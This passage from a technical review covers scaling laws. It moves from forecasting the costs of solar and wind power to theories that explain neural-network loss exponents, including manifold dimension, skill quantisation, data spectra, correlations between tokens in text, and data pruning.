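| 10 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 5.5 |

With little data, the forecast error soon grows almost in proportion to how far ahead the forecast looks. Shocks also tend to carry over from one year to the next, which makes long-range errors about a sixth larger. Lafond and colleagues tested the theory on their 51 technologies, using six years of data for each forecast and looking up to 20 years ahead. The spread of the errors roughly matched the theory, and Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's.

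Both studies gave Wright's law an advantage by using the actual later production figures. A forecaster would have to predict production too, and errors in that prediction would add to the error in the cost forecast.

At least one real forecast is now old enough to check. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) used Moore's law to project the price of solar modules from data up to 2013, when they cost $0.82 per watt. At the paper's rate of decline, about 10% a year, they would cost $0.30 per watt in 2023. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the 2023 cost at about $0.26, in 2020 dollars. The original method gives a 95% range from about a quarter of the central forecast to four times that forecast, so the close match was partly luck.

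### Costs that did not fall

Solar panels were a favourable case because they have become cheaper for decades. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant fall in cost, including crude oil, petrol, cane sugar and nuclear electricity. American nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive over the period they show, and for several decades experts underestimated its cost by a factor of about three. The price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years with no long-term trend.

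Lafond and colleagues took their 51 technologies from the 53 that remained. This selection used each technology's whole record, including the years being forecast. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave out nuclear power, which later became more expensive. The published errors therefore describe technologies that kept improving, and errors for a new technology could be larger. Farmer and Lafond found that even in this favourable sample, forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to be too optimistic.

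Nagy and colleagues did not filter their data in this way, and they kept cane sugar. But they required at least ten years of unbroken cost and production data, which probably excluded many products that failed early. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is strongly biased because the data came from published experience curves.

A technology's cost can also level off when only part of it is falling. Baumgärtner and Farmer separated the cost of wind power into the turbine and everything else needed to build a wind farm, such as installation and permits. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, but the other construction costs have not fallen in almost three decades, perhaps because larger turbines are harder to install. If these trends continue, wind power will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually level off near $35. Both parts of solar power's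 construction cost have fallen, so Baumgärtner and Farmer predict no such floor for solar.

The choice between Wright's law and Moore's law will soon matter more for solar power. At current rates of growth, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. Moore's law predicts that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while Wright's law predicts $12 to $15 under plausible scenarios for slower growth. As Nagy and colleagues explain, researchers can tell which law forecasts better only from technologies whose production stops growing exponentially, and their database contained too few of these.

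## Fitting a smooth function to data of many dimensions

In McNerney and colleagues' model of technology costs, the exponent is −1/d, where d is the number of components that have to improve together. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derived a similar exponent for neural networks, −4/d, where d is the number of dimensions of the data. Theirs was the first major theory to explain the values of these exponents. In their theory, a network divides the range of possible inputs into small regions and fits a simple function in each. A larger network can use smaller regions, which makes its errors smaller.

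The number of dimensions here is usually far smaller than the number of measurements. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. But if a set of these photographs showed a single lamp and only the angle and brightness varied, two numbers would identify each picture. The pictures would lie on a two-dimensional surface in a space of 3,072 dimensions, much as a crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a room. Mathematicians call such a surface a manifold, and the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it is its intrinsic dimension. Sharma and Kaplan assume that a trained network represents its data on such a manifold, keeping only the features that matter for the task.

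### Deriving the exponent

1. Suppose the data fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and a network with N parameters divides it into N smaller cubes. Each small cube has a side of h = N^(−1/d).
2. The simplest fit is a constant value in each small cube. A smooth function changes across the cube by an amount roughly proportional to h, so the error is proportional to h.
3. A straight, sloping fit follows the function's slope as well as its value. The remaining error comes from the function's curvature and is proportional to h².
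4. Mean squared error, a common loss for numerical predictions, turns this into h⁴. Cross-entropy gives the same result. The reducible loss is zero when the predicted probabilities are exact and can never be negative, so for small errors it grows as their square.
5. Substituting h = N^(−1/d) gives a reducible loss proportional to N^(−4/d).

Step 3 fits networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. Such a network always computes a function made of linear pieces. If the pieces were constant instead, the exponent would be −2/d.

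A hundredfold increase in N cuts the loss by a factor of 10,000 if d is 2, but by a factor of only 2.5 if d is 20. A high dimension also explains why the straight line can be so long. Halving h takes 2^d times as many parameters, so when d is 20, a network has to grow about a millionfold to double its resolution.

The same arithmetic applies when refining the grid in a numerical calculation. Halving the spacing of a three-dimensional grid, such as one used in weather forecasting, requires eight times as many points. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, give the general rule that the error with K regions falls as K^(−s/d), where s measures how smooth the function is and how closely each piece can follow it. For straight pieces, s = 2, so the squared error falls as K^(−4/d).

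Unlike the grid, which an engineer chooses, a network's regions emerge from training. A network may also reuse the same parameters in many regions, so that K grows as N^γ. The exponent is then proportional to γ/d, and a loss curve alone cannot determine γ and d separately. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) report in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that many theorists think of a real network as a coarse approximation to an infinitely large one, as a grid approximates continuous space. They add that nobody has yet made this idea precise or proved it.

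### Tests on artificial data, images and text

To test the theory, Sharma and Kaplan needed to measure d separately from the exponent. They estimated it from the distances between each data point and its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a d-dimensional surface, the second distance is more than μ times the first for a fraction μ^(−d) of the points. For μ = 1.5, this fraction is 44% in two dimensions but 0.03% in twenty. They applied the method to the numbers in a network's last hidden layer. The method is fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions and usually underestimates d above that.

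They began with artificial data, training networks to imitate a random "teacher" network that depended on 2 to 19 inputs. The theory predicts that d equals 4/α, where α is the exponent without its minus sign, and the two agreed closely. The measured dimension varied by only about 10% as the networks grew.

In a more demanding test, the teacher's output was the sum of separate functions with different inputs. A network can learn each function separately. The exponent should therefore depend only on the largest of the functions' dimensions, while the measured dimension should be roughly the sum of those dimensions.

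| Teacher | Measured dimension | 4/α |
|---|---|---|
| One function of 3 inputs | 2.98 | 3.3 |
| One function of 6 inputs | 5.31 | 4.9 |
| Two functions of 3 inputs | 5.52 | 2.46 |
| Three functions of 3 inputs | 7.29 | 2.66 |
| One of 3 inputs and one of 6 | 7.86 | 5.76 |

In the last three rows, 4/α is close to the predicted values of 3, 3 and 6. These are good tests because the theory predicted in advance how the simple rule would fail.

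The results for real data were weaker. For small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, the measured dimension was about 15 to 18 and roughly matched 4/α. But even the smallest networks did better on their training images than on new ones, which makes the exponent hard to interpret. The power laws were less clear for three other image collections. Other researchers, using stronger networks on CIFAR-10, had found an exponent of about 0.5 and a dimension of about 8. These values also agree with the formula, but the dimension is about half that measured with the small networks, so d depends on the network as well as on the data.

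Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 dimensions for the smallest GPT-2 language model, but Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 gives 4/α = 53. Sharma and Kaplan regard this mismatch as acceptable because 4/d is a lower limit on the exponent. A function with some simple structure, like the sums above, is easier to learn than its dimension suggests, so its exponent can be larger. But with d = 90, any exponent above 0.044 is consistent with the theory, so the result does little to support it.

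### Is language 53-dimensional or 12-dimensional?

Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 exponent of 0.34 gives a 4/α of about 12, which is 41 lower than the value from 2020. This difference is large, since each dimension added to a grid multiplies the number of points needed for a fine resolution. Yet both values describe language models trained on ordinary text, whose dimension did not change that much in two years.

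*The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) attributes the higher value to large models that Kaplan and colleagues trained on too little text. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because they measured 0.076 on models with ample text. They fitted their curve without a floor, which understates the exponent. Under the Chinchilla formula, a model with 400 million parameters and unlimited text has a loss of about 2.17 nats, of which only 0.48 is reducible, so a curve fitted without a floor near that size would have an exponent of about 0.076 instead of 0.34. The match doesn't hold at sizes far from this one, but it shows that omitting the floor can raise the estimated number of dimensions from 12 to 53.

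The 4 in the formula is also uncertain for language models, because many transformers use smooth units instead of ReLUs. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* uses 2/α, which gives language about 5.7 dimensions. In *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, Havrilla and Liao (2024) proved limits on the error of transformers whose data lie on a d-dimensional surface, assuming only that the function has no sudden jumps or infinitely steep slopes. Their exponents, 2/d for parameters and 2/(2 + d) for data, also have a 2 instead of a 4.

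Direct measurements do not settle the question. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) measured the dimension of language models' internal representations for other purposes.

| Measurement | Dimension |
|---|---|
| Sharma and Kaplan: last tokens of 10,000 separate texts | over 90 |
| Sharma and Kaplan: 1,024 tokens from one text | about 7 |
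| Havrilla and Liao: tokens from many documents | 13 to 20 |
| *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*: highest layer value in each of six models | 19 to 22 |
| *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*: models of various sizes | 5 to 38 |

Sharma and Kaplan's two values come from the same model, so the choice of text and tokens matters. If the true dimension is about 20, the theory predicts an exponent of at least 4/20, or 0.2. An exponent of 0.34 is consistent with this and 0.076 is not, so whether the results support the theory depends on whether the fitted curve had a floor.

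Havrilla and Liao also compared predicted and measured exponents, using models with 125 million parameters and three collections of text: web pages, database code and simple children's stories. Their predictions for the data exponent were within 0.02 of the measured values, and they correctly predicted that the stories would be easiest to learn. But all three measured data exponents lay between 0.10 and 0.15, so guessing 0.125 for each would have been off by at most 0.025. They also fitted straight lines to the total loss, without allowing for a floor. Their predictions for the model-size exponent were less accurate.

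### When data or parameters are scarce

Sharma and Kaplan's derivation assumes unlimited data. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer et al., 2021; journal version 2024), which Sharma and Kaplan co-authored, extended it to limited data. If a large model has D training examples, the typical distance from a new input to the nearest example falls as D^(−1/d). The loss therefore falls as a power of D with an exponent proportional to 1/d, as it does with the number of parameters. Bahri and colleagues call this resolution-limited scaling.

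When a small network has far more data than it needs, its loss is close to the best that a network of its size can achieve. A small excess remains because the training set is a random sample, which shifts the fitted parameters by an amount proportional to D^(−1/2), like the error in estimating the bias of a weighted coin. Near its minimum the loss grows as the square of this shift, so the excess is proportional to 1/D. This is called variance-limited scaling, and its exponent is 1 whatever the dimension of the data. A very wide network with little data behaves similarly. Its random starting values make it differ from an infinitely wide network, and the resulting excess loss is proportional to 1/width.

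| | More training data | A larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Data are scarce | Resolution-limited, exponent proportional to 1/d | Variance-limited, exponent 1 in width |
| Parameters are scarce | Variance-limited, exponent 1 | Resolution-limited, exponent proportional to 1/d |

*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) stresses that both kinds of scaling occur in the same model. The loss scales with the scarce resource by the resolution-limited exponent and with the plentiful one by the variance-limited exponent. Bahri and colleagues measured variance-limited exponents close to 1 for several kinds of network, data and loss. The exponents for language models are much smaller, between about 0.08 and 0.37, so on this account the models are mainly resolution-limited.

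Bahri and colleagues also derived the resolution-limited exponent for models simple enough to solve. These models learn a function as a sum of patterns, from coarse to fine. Suppose the i-th pattern adds an amount proportional to i^−(1+α) to the loss until the model learns it. With enough data to learn the first D patterns, the remaining loss is the sum of all later contributions, which is proportional to D^−α. A space with more dimensions has many more patterns at each level of detail, so the contributions shrink more slowly as i increases, and α is smaller. A limit on parameters restricts how many patterns the model can learn in the same way, so data and parameters should have the same exponent.

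This lets us test the predictions without measuring d. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected Chinchilla exponents are 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, which are nearly equal, as Bahri and colleagues predict. Havrilla and Liao's formulas predict a data exponent of 0.26 when the parameter exponent is 0.35. Havrilla and Liao reported closer agreement (0.25 predicted, 0.28 observed), but they used the original Chinchilla values.

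### Changing the data or the network

If the exponent reflects the geometry of the inputs, changing the labels should not affect it. Bahri and colleagues merged the 100 classes of an image collection into fewer, broader ones, and the exponent for data did not visibly change. Adding random noise to the images in another collection changed it strongly, as the theory suggests, since noise adds dimensions. But the relation between 4/α and the measured dimension was much less clear for real images than for artificial data.

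A change of architecture should affect the exponent only by changing d. This would explain why Hestness and colleagues found that better architectures lowered only the coefficient. Sharma and Kaplan (2022), in *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*, the journal version of their paper, list this prediction about architecture as the only one they did not test themselves.

Liu and Tegmark (2023), in *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, found a simple case in which the architecture matters and the theory fails. They trained networks with one hidden layer to compute y = x². This function has one input, so d = 1 and the exponent should be 4. With ReLU-type units, the loss at first fell as N^−4, where N is the number of units, but the decline soon slowed to N^−1. With smooth units, the loss fell as N^−1 throughout.

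They suggest that a wide network contains many small networks that each solve the problem approximately, and that averaging n of them divides the squared error by n. They have since called this theory questionable, though they stand by the measurements. Bahri and colleagues also expect an exponent of 1 in width for variance-limited scaling. In a language model the width grows roughly as the cube root of the number of parameters, so a loss proportional to 1/width would have an exponent of 1/3 in parameters. This explanation doesn't depend on a data surface, yet its exponent is as close to Chinchilla's 0.34 as any choice of dimension could give.

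### Does text have a dimension?

Words can't be changed by small amounts, as the brightness of a photograph can, so researchers measure the dimension of text inside a trained network, which represents each token as a list of numbers. Whereas physicists know a magnet's number of dimensions before they measure anything, Havrilla and Liao had to train a model before they could estimate the dimension d of text and predict how other models would improve.

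The representations may not form a smooth surface either. On a d-dimensional surface, the number of tokens within a distance r of a given token should grow roughly as r^d. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested this in the embedding tables of four language models, including GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The dimension varied widely from token to token, and near many tokens it changed abruptly with distance. But these embeddings are the input to a network, and the geometry could be smoother in the last hidden layer, which is the layer Sharma and Kaplan's theory describes.

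For some tasks d does not exist. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Symmetry without a manifold*, studied addition on a clock face with p hours, where p is a prime number. With 23 hours, 20 + 5 = 2. In the exact solution, the p numbers are arranged so symmetrically that every number's two nearest neighbours are equally far from it, so the neighbour method has no variation in distance from which to estimate d. On a trained network, the method estimated 68 dimensions in a space that has only 64. The loss fell exponentially with width, not as a power law. This fits the idea that smooth surfaces produce power laws, but Barkeshli and colleagues found power laws in transformers trained on random walks between discrete points, where there is no obvious surface.

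Simon and colleagues conclude that researchers still do not know why the loss follows a power law or what determines its exponent. According to *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, no earlier theory could predict the exponents of a modern language model trained on real text. The paper predicts the exponent for training data from statistics of the text, without requiring a dimension.

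## Power laws passed on from the statistics of text

The American linguist George Kingsley Zipf popularised the rule that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" makes up about 7% of the words, and "of", the second most common word, appears about half as often. Auerbach's rule for cities has the same form, and word frequencies are also heavy-tailed. If a text had 50,000 different words and followed Zipf's law exactly, the words ranked below the thousandth would make up about a third of it.

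A program that has learned the thousand most common words therefore still has a lot to learn, but each further word helps less than the one before. Several theories derive the power law in a model's loss from this imbalance. Their exponents come from how quickly the frequencies fall, and the theories don't assume a smooth surface or a particular number of dimensions.

### A learner that only memorises

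Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, studied about the simplest learner possible. Each training example is an item, such as a word, with a label, such as its part of speech. The learner stores every pair, recalls the label if the item appears again, and fails on any item it has not met. After D examples, an item with probability p is still new with probability (1 − p)^D. The expected error is therefore

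error = Σ p_k·(1 − p_k)^D

where p_k is the probability of the k-th most common item. Suppose that p_k is proportional to k^−(1+α), with α above zero. This is slightly steeper than Zipf's law, which cannot hold for an endless list of items because the probabilities would not add up to 1.

1. Items with a probability well above 1/D have almost certainly appeared, and items well below it almost certainly have not. The boundary lies at the rank where k^−(1+α) is about 1/D, so it grows as D^(1/(1+α)).
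2. The error is roughly the total probability of all the items beyond the boundary. For a boundary at rank k, this total is proportional to k^−α.
3. Combining the two gives an error proportional to D^(−α/(1+α)).

With α = 0.1, the data exponent is 0.09. A long tail of rare items can therefore easily produce small exponents like those that puzzled Hestness and colleagues.

Other distributions give different curves. If there are only m items, all equally common, the error falls exponentially, as e^(−D/m). If the probabilities themselves fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/D, which is steeper than most experiments have found. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) draws a similar contrast between exponential learning, when the situations are all alike, and power-law learning, when many of them are rare.

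### Skills learned in order of frequency

To predict text, a model needs skills as well as memorised labels. For example, to continue "2534 + 7261 =" it has to be able to add, because it can't store every possible sum. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a network learns separate facts and skills, which they call quanta. In their account, a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful quanta first.

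1. Suppose the k-th most useful skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), and that lacking it adds the same amount to the loss on each of those predictions.
2. After the network has learned n skills, its reducible loss comes from all the later ones, so it is proportional to the sum of k^−(α+1) over every k above n.
3. For large n, the sum is close to an integral, which equals n^−α/α. The reducible loss is therefore proportional to n^−α.
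4. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the exponent for parameters is α.
5. If every skill takes the same number of relevant examples to learn, n grows as D^(1/(1+α)), as in Hutter's model. The exponent for data is then α/(1+α).

In the following example, α is 1 and a missing skill adds 1 nat of loss to each prediction that needs it. The last column gives the share of the remaining loss that the latest skill removed.

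| Skills learned | Reducible loss, in nats | Removed by the latest skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.392 | 61% |
| 10 | 0.058 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 | 0.1% |

When the network has learned ten times as many skills, about a tenth of the loss remains. The first few skills each reduce the loss by a large amount, but by the hundredth, each skill reduces it by only 1%, so a graph of the total loss looks smooth. On the predictions that need the hundredth skill, however, the loss doesn't fall until the network learns that skill, and then it falls by the whole extra nat.

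The power law doesn't depend on such sudden jumps, since in Hutter's formula the expected error on each item falls gradually and the exponent for data is the same. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), which extends the quantisation model, suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel. It also connects this account with the one based on dimension. In part of the range it covers, the account that gives the smaller exponent determines the loss.

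### Parity puzzles and a language model

To test whether networks can behave like this, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 puzzles. Each input had 100 bits (zeros or ones) and a marker showing which puzzle to solve. The answer to each puzzle was whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd or even number of ones, and each puzzle used a different set. The kth most common puzzle appeared with a frequency proportional to k^−1.4, so α was 0.4.

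Small networks with one hidden layer solved the puzzles roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each puzzle stayed level for a while and then dropped, but the average loss over all the puzzles fell as a power law in the number of parameters, the number of examples and the length of training. The theory predicted the exponents less accurately. For the length of training, it predicted 0.29, but the measured exponent was 0.45 because the networks learned the rarer puzzles faster than expected.

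Skills are harder to test for in language because nobody has a list of them. Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters outside the embedding. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. If skills are discrete, most predictions must depend on many of them at once. They concede that treating learning as a smooth process might be simpler, and they say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption.

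They also tried to find the skills by grouping 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well. They computed how the loss on each token would change with each parameter, and grouped tokens whose patterns of change were similar. One group consisted of numbers that continued a sequence, which suggests a skill of counting up. The loss of the Pythia models fell with an exponent of 0.083, so the size of the group with rank k should have been proportional to k^−1.083. The measured exponent was −1.24.

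They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so this agreement is weak evidence. On the parity puzzles, where the true exponent was −1.4, their method gave about −1.1. The 0.083 also comes from a power law fitted to the total loss, whereas α in the theory describes the reducible loss. Besiroglu and colleagues' exponent of 0.35, from a fit that allows for a floor, would imply group sizes falling as k^−1.35. The measurement is also compatible with that, though the models and texts differ.

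Researchers can test this theory without identifying any skills by checking the relation it predicts between the two exponents. Michaud and colleagues noted that Hoffmann and colleagues' original values, 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, were slightly closer to the predicted relation than to equal exponents. But the corrected Chinchilla values count against the theory, as they do against Havrilla and Liao's, whose formulas imply the same relation.

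The derivation also treats skills as independent, but they may depend on one another, as multiplication depends on addition. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes artificial data in which rules build on other rules through several layers. The error on such data follows an S-shaped curve, and the amount of training data needed before the error drops grows exponentially with the number of layers.

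### Power laws in the spectrum of the data

*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) starts from variation in the data instead of separate skills. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be light or dark together, so a few broad patterns of light and dark account for much of the difference between pictures, and many finer patterns account for the rest. The spectrum of the data lists how much variation each pattern contributes, from largest to smallest.

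In the CIFAR-10 photographs, the contribution of the i-th pattern fell roughly as i^−(1+α) from about the tenth pattern onwards, over a few factors of ten. Wikipedia text gave a similar curve after GPT-2's embedding turned each token into 768 numbers. In purely random data, every pattern contributes equally, so there is no such power law, and a simple model trained on such data has no scaling law either.

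In the theory, the data contain M underlying patterns. The model receives N features, each a random mixture of the patterns, and uses D training examples to find the best way to combine the features into a prediction. As in Bahri and colleagues' solvable models, the smaller of N and D limits how many patterns the model can learn, and the loss falls as that number raised to the power −α.

With a suitable penalty against overfitting, the loss in simulations closely followed

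L ∝ (1/N + 1/D)^α − (1/M)^α

when N and D were both smaller than M. Suppose that α is 1, the model has 1,000 features and M is enormous. Increasing the training set from 1,000 examples to 10,000 lowers the loss by 45%, but unlimited further data lowers it by only another 9%. This is the plateau that Kaplan and colleagues saw in models short of parameters. To avoid it, a developer has to increase N and D together, in fixed proportion, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' advice.

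Once N and D both exceed M, no patterns remain to be learned. The loss then drops suddenly to zero if the labels have no random errors; otherwise it continues to fall, but as 1/D. Reaching the end of the spectrum would therefore speed up improvement for a model whose exponent had been below 1. Maloney and colleagues saw no sign of such an end in the published results for language models, and proposed looking for one by fitting M as models grew.

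A photograph in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 numbers, which seems to limit M to that figure. Maloney and colleagues found that passing the photographs through a layer of ReLUs extended the power law to more patterns, while a purely linear layer did not. A network's non-linear parts may therefore allow its scaling law to continue beyond the size of the raw input.

The features in this theory are random and fixed, whereas a real network learns its features. Maloney and colleagues think learned features are probably not essential to the power law. But a language model's exponent could still depend on its learned features, and the researchers measured the spectrum for text from GPT-2's embedding, which was already learned.

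### More text lets a model look further back

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, by Cagnetta, Raventós, Ganguli and Wyart, uses a different property of text, the way each token depends on earlier ones. "Ship" makes "harbour" more likely a few words later and, to a lesser degree, a hundred words later. To learn this connection, a model needs enough text to distinguish it from chance. The theory has two exponents, both measured on the text. In this theory, n is now a number of tokens.

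The exponent β describes how quickly correlations between tokens weaken with distance. The correlation for a pair of tokens is how often they occur n tokens apart, minus how often they would if the two positions were unrelated. The strongest pattern in the table of these differences weakens with distance as n^−β.

The exponent γ describes how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as context grows. Let H(n) be the entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens, and let H(∞) be its limit as n goes to infinity. In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg re-examined Claude Shannon's data on the predictability of English and proposed that uncertainty falls as a power law of context length. One form of his hypothesis is that H(n) − H(∞) is proportional to n^−γ.

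The exponent for training data follows in four steps:

1. Estimating the correlations from D tokens of text produces random errors proportional to D^−½, as when estimating the bias of a coin.
2. A correlation at distance n stands out only if n^−β is larger than these errors. This requires D to be at least proportional to n^(2β).
3. Turning this around, D tokens allow the model to use context up to a horizon proportional to D^(1/(2β)).
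4. Suppose the model makes nearly the best possible use of the context within the horizon. Its loss is then close to the entropy at the horizon, and its reducible loss is proportional to (D^(1/(2β)))^−γ, or D^(−γ/(2β)).

The data exponent is therefore γ/(2β). If β is 0.9, doubling the horizon takes about 3.5 times as much text, and lengthening it tenfold takes about 63 times as much.

Step 4 depends on the network. If the network learned to use nearby tokens slowly, that would determine the exponent instead. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this for contexts of up to 12 tokens, with enough text that the horizon was already longer than the context. At every length, the remaining loss fell faster than D^(−γ/(2β)), as the theory requires. They expect shallow networks and methods with fixed features to fail this condition, which would exclude models like Maloney and colleagues' from this account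 of language.

### Predictions for children's stories and Wikipedia

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both exponents for TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and for WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles. They then trained language models from scratch on different amounts of text from each. The last row of the table gives 95% ranges based on the eight smallest amounts.

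| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Observed data exponent | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The predictions match the observations without any constants adjusted to fit. But the two observed exponents differ by only about 0.025, so they aren't a strong test of the formula.

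A stronger test uses the loss at each context length n. As the amount of text grows, a model's loss with four tokens of context falls and then levels off. With 64 tokens, the longer context starts to lower the loss only when there is much more text. According to the theory, these curves have the same shape on different scales, so dividing the amount of text by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ should put them all on one curve.

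For GPT-2-style models, the curves collapsed in this way on both collections. On TinyStories, the match became visibly worse when β was outside its measured range or γ was outside 0.31 to 0.34. This supports the individual values of β and γ, whereas the final exponent tests only their ratio. The exception was models built like Meta's LLaMA and trained on TinyStories, whose curves matched best with β near 0.65. That value would imply a data exponent of 0.25, but the models' overall loss was compatible with the original prediction of 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

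Measuring γ also involves neural networks. The number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can find H(n) by counting how often each context occurs. Cagnetta and colleagues instead used the losses of their best-trained models as estimates. Several designs gave consistent values, including Mamba, which is not a transformer, and infini-gram, which looks up matching passages in the text. In 2016, Takahira and colleagues had found a γ of 0.23 by compressing texts, mostly news articles, character by character. These results make it unlikely that γ merely reflects the design of transformers.

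The WikiText measurements are more limited. The central value of γ comes from only three context lengths, because the estimates for longer contexts had not settled. The correlations also follow two power laws, one for distances up to about 32 tokens and another beyond. Cagnetta and colleagues used the first because the horizon in their experiments fell within that range. With enough text to move the horizon past 32 tokens, the theory would require a different β.

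They also fitted both γ and the observed data exponents without first subtracting a floor from the losses. This would lower both by about the same proportion where the losses are similar, so the agreement could remain. But both would then depend on the range of the fit, and neither 0.185 nor 0.141 is directly comparable with the 0.37 from the corrected Chinchilla fit. On TinyStories, the observed exponent fell from about 0.19 when fitted to the five smallest amounts of text to about 0.16 when fitted to twelve. A floor could cause this, and so could the models' limited context, since the predicted power law ends when the horizon reaches the longest context a model can take in.

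The longest horizon in these experiments was a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Developers now train models on trillions of tokens, with contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. If the same power law held over the whole distance, with a β of 0.9, a horizon a thousand times longer would require about 250,000 times as much text. But correlations within a novel or a computer program may not weaken in the same way as those within a paragraph.

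Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that many deep networks may form a universality class, in which the exponents depend on the text and the coefficients depend on the network. But they don't regard the exponent as a limit on every design. On artificial data with nested rules, convolutional networks, which apply the same operation at every position, can learn from less data than the theory suggests.

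### Changing the data on purpose

If the data determine the exponent, changing the data should change it. Michaud and colleagues varied α in the parity puzzles, making the rare ones more or less common. The loss always followed a power law. Its exponent for parameters rose with α, but more steeply than predicted, from below α when α was small to above it when α was large. The exponent for data was much higher than predicted when α was small. Michaud and colleagues think this was because they stopped training when the average loss was lowest, before the networks had learned some of the puzzles. When they also counted puzzles learned later, the number learned grew with the data roughly as the theory predicts. The experiment supports the idea that power laws can pass from data to loss, but other networks have followed power laws on data that contain none. One proposal is that power laws inherited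 from the data and those that arise without them appear at different stages of training.

A developer might also try to make the error fall faster than a power law by discarding redundant examples. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) analysed this for a perceptron, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Examples close to the boundary are hard to classify, but they reveal its position more precisely than easy ones. With randomly chosen examples, the error falls as 1/D. If the developer keeps a fixed fraction, such as the hardest 20%, the error at first falls exponentially with the number kept, but then falls as 1/D again. For the exponential fall to continue, the developer has to keep a smaller fraction as the collection grows.

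This also requires an accurate ranking of the examples. In the theory, the ranking comes from a rough first estimate of the boundary. If that estimate is tilted by 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a large collection brings no further gain, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46%. When data are scarce, keeping the easy examples works better, because the classifier has not yet learned the basics.

Sorscher and colleagues then tested pruning on image classifiers, not language models. On three collections of photographs, the error fell faster than a power law in the number of images kept. As predicted, this depended on the quality of the ranking. For photographs of house numbers, a ranking from a briefly trained network produced a power law again, while one from a network trained ten times longer did not. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, most ranking methods did poorly, and the best let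 them discard about 20% of the images without losing accuracy.

The result attracted attention because it seemed to offer a way to avoid the cost of scaling. However, *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argued that methods that score each example and keep the highest-scoring ones perform poorly when they keep about 30% of the data or less. They distort the distribution of the data so much that most do worse than random selection. Since an exponential fall depends on keeping ever smaller fractions, these methods cannot beat the power law.

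Hutter's model suggests a further obstacle to pruning data with a heavy tail. A perfect pruning method would keep one copy of each item and discard every repeat. After K different items, the error would be the total probability of the items still missing, which is proportional to K^−α. The exponent would improve from α/(1+α) to α (from 0.26 to 0.35 if α is 0.35), but the curve would still be a power law. The collection being pruned would also have to grow as K^(1+α), because each new item is rarer than the last.

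## Power laws that arise without any in the data

If the loss gets its power law from a power law in the data, then data without one should give some other curve. Barkeshli and colleagues tested this with random walks on a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Their graph had 8,192 nodes and 53,292 edges, with each edge joining a random pair of nodes. Each step of a walk goes to a neighbour of the current node, and every neighbour is equally likely. The sequence of nodes is the training text, and each node is a token.

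These sequences lack the properties that the theories in the previous section depend on. A node has about 13 neighbours, and few have many more, so token frequencies have no heavy tail. The next node depends only on the current one, and correlations with earlier positions decay exponentially.

Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to predict the next node in a random walk on a graph. The loss still fell as a power law above a floor, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. The power law fit better than an exponential curve, with a squared error about 7 times smaller for parameters and 24 times smaller for data. Because the walker crosses every edge equally often in the long run, the loss of a learner that only memorised, like Hutter's, should have fallen exponentially.

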